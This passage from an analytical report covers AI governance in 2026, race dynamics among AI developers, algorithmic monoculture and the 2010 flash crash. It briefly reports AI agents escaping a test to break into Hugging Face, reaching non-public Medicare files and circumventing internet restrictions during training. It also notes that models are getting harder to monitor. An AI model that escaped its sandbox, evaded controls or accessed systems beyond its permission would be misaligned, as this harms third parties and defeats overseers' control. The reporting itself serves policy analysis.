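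In September the Commission announced that it was building secure environments to test models itself, so that it would not have to rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems had been involved in several safety incidents that year. Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). They also asked for more information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

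Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers before enforcement began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By late November, nearly four months in, the Commission was still asking questions. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then urged EU leaders to let the Commission go further, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

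Four months is too short to call this a failure. Regulators normally collect evidence before they punish anyone, and a hasty fine might not survive in court. Political pressure also constrains them. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

A small staff must also choose what to look at. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS against focusing all of the Commission's enforcement effort on cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. Her warning applies especially to harms that build up slowly, which may never make headlines.

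### The US attorneys general and finance

The United States lacks a federal system of AI oversight. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states or territories, asked Congress to create one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). They came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Their letter warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", along with critical infrastructure and national security, according to ABC News's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). The headline's count apparently leaves out New York.

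The warning about finance is only one clause in a general appeal. The letter's main example is an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is serious evidence about how well a developer controls its own systems, but it doesn't show how AI would bring down a bank or a market.

In their letter, the attorneys general ask for the information and specialist support they would need to use the powers they already have. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), a law firm's weekly bulletin, they want mandatory safety testing, uniform incident reports with published findings, and safety leadership that does not depend on commercial incentives. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws in force.

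Federal banking regulators left AI agents out of their guidance throughout the year, as Pape (2026) notes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Banks still have a general legal duty to manage their risks, but they have to work out for themselves what careful use of an agent looks like.

### Twelve weeks in the Medicare portal case

A government may not learn of an AI incident until months after it happens. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files through a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

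Most of that delay passed before OpenAI knew. The company took 44 to 74 days to discover the access, depending on the day in August when it did so, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. A rule requiring developers to report incidents promptly after discovery would have shortened only the second part of the delay, because the first depended on how closely OpenAI was watching its agents.

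This incident should have been fairly easy to detect, since one company ran the agent and one government was responsible for the files. One incident can't establish how long discovery usually takes, and others may have been discovered much faster. But the Commission's questions in November suggest that the problem extends beyond Australia. European officials had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which means they had no reliable count of their own.

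### Where oversight has been quick

Governments sometimes get first-hand information about advanced AI models before the public can use them. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States followed with its own, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both employ technical specialists who test advanced models. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

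Such testing can also lead to fast repairs. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day of being told. The repairs required no new law and were made faster than any legislature could have acted.

The institutes have the technical skill that the AI Office is struggling to recruit, but they lack its legal powers. They obtained access to these models through voluntary agreements, so a developer that falls out with a government can decline to take part. Tests before release can show what a model is capable of, such as whether it helps with cyberattacks. But even with more staff or stronger powers, the institutes could not use such tests to learn what will happen to a labour market or a court system once millions of people use the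 model.

Some regulators have acted quickly under laws written before the current AI boom. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks while OpenAI made changes. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the social network X, the European Commission opened an investigation of X's Grok tool under the Digital Services Act. At the time, the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against model developers was still months away.

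EU lawmakers also responded quickly to such images. They banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Commission opened its investigation. The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. American states are also acting without waiting for Congress. New York is investigating OpenAI over possible risks to consumers, and California is examining the Hugging Face incident and speeding up the application of its new AI safety laws, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026).

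These cases are good evidence against the claim that institutions always respond too late. In each case, officials could see the problem without collecting new statistics, and they knew which company to approach. In the Italian and Grok cases, they also already had a law they could use.

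## Why would careful actors each choose what harms them all?

Regulators would have less to do if the companies that build and use AI held back on their own. The argument assumes they won't, even though each acts reasonably and the harm reaches them too. This assumption needs explaining, because a company that foresees harm to itself has an obvious reason to stop.

### A game with two developers

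Suppose two developers are competing to build a very capable AI system, and winning is worth 100 to either. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to work carefully or fast. If both are careful, they have equal chances of winning and the risk of a disaster is 2%. If only one goes fast, it has a 90% chance of winning and the risk is 10%. If both go fast, their chances are equal again and the risk is 20%. These numbers are invented.

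Assume first that a disaster only destroys the prize. Two careful developers each expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast developer expects 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 and the careful one expects 9. Two fast developers each expect 40.

| A developer's expected payoff | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 | 9 |
| Fast | 81 | 40 |

Each developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, going fast yields 81 instead of 49, and if the rival goes fast, it yields 40 instead of 9. So both go fast and get 40, when both could have had 49 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better forecasts would not help, since both developers already know every number in the table. A promise to be careful would help only if someone could enforce it.

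In this version, however, a disaster is no worse for a developer than losing the race. A real catastrophe would presumably be much worse, for the company's owners and staff as well as everyone else. Suppose a disaster also lowers each developer's payoff by *L*. With a careful rival, being careful is worth 49 − 0.02*L* and going fast is worth 81 − 0.1*L*, so caution is better once *L* exceeds 400. With a fast rival, being careful is worth 9 − 0.1*L* and going fast is worth 40 − 0.2*L*, so caution is better once *L* exceeds 310. When *L* is more than 400, caution is better whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears even though both developers are as selfish as before. Between 310 and 400, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken.

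A disaster in which each developer would lose more than four times the prize therefore can't produce the trap if both developers know the risks and give the loss its full weight. A catastrophe of that size can produce the trap only if the loss falls on others, or if developers doubt or discount it. Shareholders in a limited company, for example, can lose no more than they invested, however much bystanders lose. A developer that believes every risk is a tenth of the stated figure is sure to prefer caution only if *L* exceeds 4,900. And if a developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of 1,000 that arrives in ten years counts as only 386 today, just below the threshold.

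The effect of *L* also depends on how much speed helps. If a lone fast developer won 60% of the time instead of 90%, careful play would always be best once *L* exceeded 62.5. Competition can even favour safety when customers will pay for it, as many car buyers will. It is most likely to weaken safety measures that protect people who aren't customers.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, this time between countries. Its reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) is a future one. In its formal model, each country maximises its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for a disaster, so almost by definition both countries cut safety work to the minimum. The conclusion would be weaker if governments gave even modest weight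 to a future catastrophe.

### Who wins a race, and how safely

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of such a race, with any number of teams, *n*. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*. The project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

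A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The two-developer game can be put on the same scale, with *e* = 100/(100 + *L*). Enmity is 1 when *L* is 0, meaning a disaster only destroys the prize, and falls to 0.2 when *L* is 400.

If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', a team that cuts safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the harm balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams *n* or the enmity *e* between them rises. If *μ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

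Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's skill. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2, so the range of skill counts twice as much as the range of safety.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
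| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column here. But when teams know only their own skill, and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut back on safety and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

Knowing how skilled the teams are makes matters worse because some teams learn that they have to take risks. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead over the second team, the more it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams that don't know anyone's skill can't tell that the race is close, so they don't react to it.

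*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar payoffs for countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The argument is plausible for the same reason that a large *L* ends the two-developer dilemma. When *W* is small compared with the loss from a disaster, losing safely is not so bad.

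### What changes when developers can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can also change speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety research.

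When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. The firms hold back because a disaster would cost them years of future profits, which a single round of the two-developer game leaves out.

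Suppose two equally advanced firms would increase their profits by 10% a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If they slowed to match safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms do better by racing unless racing brings a constant risk of disaster of more than 5% a year. Most people would want companies to slow down at a far lower risk, but the firms in the model consider only their own profits.

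Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible. In a one-off contest, knowing that the race is close gives a leader a reason to cut safety. When firms compete over time, they need to see what their rivals are doing so that each can hold back only as long as the others do.

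Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each motive for racing contributes. In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

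Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that companies choose to race at that speed, so neither figure is a prediction of the model. The model is more useful for showing what would make companies race that fast. At the assumed speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If companies only discounted the future and ignored the danger to their rivals, they would slow down, because they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of as little as 0.0075. The companies in the model keep racing because arriving first improves their chances of winning the prize.

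Removing that contest closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But the share depends on the order of the calculation, and Gan's average over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Even on these assumptions, making companies pay for the harm they cause others would address only part of the problem. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

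Competition also seems to affect how people behave in experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players, acting as companies, choose between safe and unsafe development for nine rounds on average. An unsafe round brings 1.5 units of progress and a safe one brings 1, but every unsafe choice adds to the chance that the player loses all its winnings at the end. That loss falls on the player who takes the risk, so players who choose the unsafe option are not ignoring harm to bystanders. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Company boards may behave differently from volunteers in a short game, but the finding is a reason to watch trailing developers as closely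 as the leader.

### Firms that lay off each other's customers

The same kind of trap can arise without a race to be first. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. A firm that lays people off keeps all the savings on wages. But those workers are also customers, and they then spend less at every firm in the sector, so most of the lost revenue falls on the firm's rivals.

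Let *s* be what a firm saves by automating one job. Each automated job also reduces demand for the sector's products by *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on those products, and *η* is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits. With *N* firms, each bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. Automation gets harder as a firm does more of it, so automating one more job costs *kα*, where *k* is a constant and *α* is the share of jobs already automated. Each firm stops when *kα* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*. Total profits would be highest if they all stopped earlier, at *kα* = *s* − *ℓ*.

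In one of the paper's illustrations there are seven firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. If the wage is 100, each automated job saves 70 and destroys 35 of demand, but the firm itself loses only 5 of that. The formulas then give the following results, with *k* set to 100:

| | Each firm decides alone | Firms maximise joint profit |
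|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Gain in profit per original job | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Workers' income compared with before | 54.5% | 75.5% |

The firms still earn more than they would without any automation, but they give up about three quarters of the possible gain, and the workers lose much more. A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so foreseeing the result doesn't change that choice. More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost demand. A monopolist would bear all of it and automate only 35% of jobs.

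In the model, a tax of 30 on each automated job, equal to the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals, would remove the excess automation. Neither a universal basic income nor a proportional tax on profits would change the incentive to automate, though the basic income would support workers. Retraining that helps people recover more of their lost pay would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

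The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income in the sector. No ordinary industry receives close to half of its own workers' pay. If the share were 2%, the difference between 65% and 35% would shrink to about one percentage point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs also hurt other sectors, so a model with many sectors would show a bigger problem. But an economy-wide model would also need to include central banks, which can cut interest rates when demand is weak, and spending by the owners who receive the extra profits. In one of the paper's extensions, such spending reduces the excess.

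The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, automation increases demand and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Their model's distinctive prediction is that profits will fall while layoffs spread. They acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far to test this, and that they have identified a "structural vulnerability" rather than a crisis already under way.

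### Does AI narrow science while helping scientists?

There is more data on a similar conflict in science. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and experts checked a sample of its decisions. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

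Scientists who used AI tended to have more successful careers. They published 3.02 times more papers each year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior researchers who used AI could expect to lead a project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for others.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of subjects the papers covered by representing each one as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were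 working on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, and the rest could have kept exploring as before. Science would become narrower if researchers dropped neglected questions to do AI work. That is plausible given the career rewards, but the comparison doesn't show that it happened. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully prove that AI caused the career benefits, although the benefits remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. Much of the data covers older machine learning methods, so the findings for tools like ChatGPT are preliminary.

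Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful, and that this seems to drive the concentration. A tool that supplies missing data might therefore have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, apparently had that effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have not yet seen the same shift in early drug development.

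Even if AI does narrow the range of topics scientists study, this is better evidence of an externality than of a trap in which every scientist loses. Scientists who use AI seem to do well, and the harm falls on whoever would have benefited from the neglected research. Part of the AI users' advantage may be temporary, though. Senior posts are limited, so if every scientist used AI, it could not put them all ahead of their colleagues, but the narrower choice of topics might remain.

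### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

The record of the leading developers in 2026 partly supports the race models but also counts against the simplest of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports, and includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

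Anthropic cited competition as one reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

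A prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect this reasoning, but Anthropic went further, claiming that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. In the two-developer game, a developer that becomes careful while its rival stays fast loses most of its chance of winning, yet the risk of disaster still falls from 20% to 10%. Anthropic's claim therefore depends on the assumption that it would handle powerful AI more safely than the rivals who would overtake it. That may be true, but every developer has an incentive to believe that it is safer than its rivals.

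In the summer, both companies paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

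OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

Neither company would have done this if going fast were always a developer's best choice. The simplest explanation is that the incidents led each company to expect to bear part of *L* itself, since further break-ins could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers.

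A short pause also reduces a developer's chance of winning much less than giving up the race does. In the two-developer game, switching from fast to careful against a fast rival cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 10%, and is worthwhile only if *L* exceeds 310. If a brief pause instead cut the chance of winning from 50% to 49% and the risk of disaster from 20% to 19%, it would be worthwhile once *L* exceeded 31. This explanation fits August better than September, because in September OpenAI set no end date and gave up a planned release.

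The companies may instead have slowed down because they care about safety for its own sake, or because they expected their rivals to slow down too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A few months of conduct by two companies is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart, but it is enough to reject the strictest version of the trap, in which no developer ever slows down alone. It also favours models in which restraint depends on the size of the risk and who bears it.

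Dropping the pledge is also compatible with pausing. Anthropic gave up a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did, but kept the freedom to stop when it chose. In the 2026 cases, developers paused after incidents traceable to their own systems. They would have much less reason to pause over harm that builds up gradually across many companies' products, because no single company would expect to bear the consequences.

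## How can AI systems that each work well fail together?

Companies usually test AI systems one at a time. A bank can check how often its own model misjudges borrowers, but this won't show whether other banks' models misjudge the same borrowers in the same month. Systems that pass such tests can still fail together in at least three ways. If many organisations rely on the same model or supplier, which researchers call monoculture, one fault can affect all of them. In a cascade, a failure spreads as each system reacts to another's failure. Systems can also settle on behaviour that benefits their owners and harms everyone else, such as charging high prices, without ever exchanging a message.

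### Ten banks and one model

In a hypothetical example, ten banks each use their own model to manage risk, and each model has a 3% chance of failing badly in any year, independently of the others. A supplier then offers all ten a better model with a 2% chance of failing. If all ten switch, each bank becomes safer, and the expected number of bank failures falls from 0.3 to 0.2 a year.

Now assume that the banking system can survive two failures at once but not three. With separate models, the chance that exactly *k* banks fail in a year is C(10, *k*) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* banks out of ten. That gives 73.74% for no failures, 22.81% for one and 3.17% for two, which leaves 0.28% for three or more. With the shared model, either all ten banks fail or none does, so the system's yearly risk of breaking down is 2%, about seven times as high.

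The comparison depends on how many failures the system can absorb:

| Failures that bring down the system | Yearly risk, separate models | Yearly risk, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.28% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 2% |

If one or two bank failures were enough to bring down the system, the shared model would be safer for the system as well as for each bank. Monoculture is dangerous when a system can cope with scattered failures but not with simultaneous ones.

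Diversity also has a drawback for customers. A bank that keeps its own model to protect the system exposes its customers to a failure every 33 years on average instead of every 50, without compensating them. A regulator that wanted every bank to use a different model would have to justify that to those customers. But the shared model would have to be about 11 times as reliable as the banks' own models for the system to be as safe as it was with separate ones.

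This assumes that the ten separate models fail independently. Suppose one of the three percentage points of risk came from a cause common to all ten, such as an error in data they all learned from. The system's risk would then be about 1.1%, four times the figure for independent models, even though each bank's own risk had not changed.

### Can a better algorithm lead to worse decisions?

In the bank example, the harm occurs only when something breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can also lower the quality of ordinary decisions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant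 who is still available.

Two firms that use the same hiring algorithm can be more likely to miss the best applicant than two firms that use less accurate recruiters. Suppose the firms hire in turn from three applicants, one excellent and two useless. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. For the algorithm, the figures are 90%, 5% and 5%. If both firms use recruiters and the first firm misses the excellent applicant, the second firm's recruiter makes a fresh judgement and picks the right person from the remaining two 85% of the time. The probability that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85, or 97%. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm can only take the next name on the same list, so the probability is 90% + 5%, or 95%.

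Each firm nevertheless does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does:

| A firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 48.5% | 44.3% |
| Algorithm | 54.3% | 47.5% |

Both firms adopt the algorithm and end up with 47.5% each, when they could have had 48.5%. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the AI race, but without any recklessness or danger. The firms' best combined result, 98.5%, comes when one uses the algorithm and the other keeps its recruiter.

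Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though human evaluators would have served them better on average. This trap is guaranteed under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second must also be better off when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. In the three-applicant case, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first between about 85% and 94% of the time. Above that range, sharing the algorithm is better for everyone.

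The loss in that case is only two percentage points, and there are theoretical reasons to expect modest losses elsewhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much overall quality a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare" in such markets. It leaves open how large the loss is in other models of monoculture. Individuals can lose more than the average, because an applicant whom the shared algorithm misjudges will be misjudged by every firm that follows it.

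### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Firms could avoid monoculture by buying from different suppliers, if the suppliers' models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do, using multiple-choice answers from 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% of the time on the larger one. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

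Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also made more similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure. If this trend continues, firms that each buy the best model available will become more alike without intending to.

Newer tests in narrower fields show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. Some of the shortfall may reflect weaker models outvoting the best one, which can happen even when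 errors are independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By a standard formula, averaging *N* equally good forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to 2.1. This comparison is only approximate because the human figures come from earlier research with other questions.

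Copies of one model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error.

Similar errors matter most when a developer uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar problem in software. In an experiment by Nogueira and co-authors with 12 models and 224 programming problems, programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs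 by majority vote brought less than half the improvement expected from independent programs.

These percentages probably overstate the danger, because they compare the models' agreement with random guessing. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who misread a question often choose the same one too. Models are also sometimes marked wrong when they are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample had failed, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test itself. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that no measurement of excess agreement is neutral, since it depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models and on which models and questions the sample contains. In a small sample, a researcher may also make the opposite error, attributing all the agreement to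 hard questions and missing a real similarity between the models.

In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by that model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Whether that is high depends on the baseline. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview, but if all 20 had perfect judgement, they would have interviewed the same quarter and excluded the other 75%. A high rate of exclusion therefore doesn't prove shared error, and it matters whether the people excluded were good candidates.

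Buying from several suppliers probably gives some protection, but less than one might expect from the number of suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing how models behave together instead of counting companies or model families. Diversity may also require giving up less accuracy than the bank example implies. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, and it proposes a way of training models to limit the errors they share while keeping each one accurate.

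### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Even when systems don't share the same errors, an error in one can spread to others. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the activity was in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

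| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 pm | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini price falls by 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 pm | Buy orders have shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes and the E-mini begins to recover |
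| 2:40 to 3:00 pm | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 pm | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. The mutual fund group wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, which is an ordinary reason to sell futures. Its program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They don't keep large holdings for long, so they soon sold again. That raised the trading volume, which made the program sell more. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next, but if the volume rose eightfold,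 it would try to sell about 7,200. Volume is a sensible guide in a calm market, where heavy trading means plenty of buyers, but on 6 May much of it came from traders reselling what they had just bought.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When only a few contracts remained at the best price, these firms bought or sold them ahead of slower traders, which pushed the price to its next level. In a calm market this only speeds up small price movements, but on 6 May it used up buy orders that were already running out.

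One actor could have prevented this crash by including a price limit in the selling program, which would have stopped the selling early. But Kirilenko and colleagues argue that any large enough sell order could have had a similar effect in a market where the usual buyers in a slump had little capacity to buy more. Like the avalanche in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's analogy, the crash had an identifiable trigger, but removing it would have left the market as vulnerable as before.

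### How circuit breakers changed

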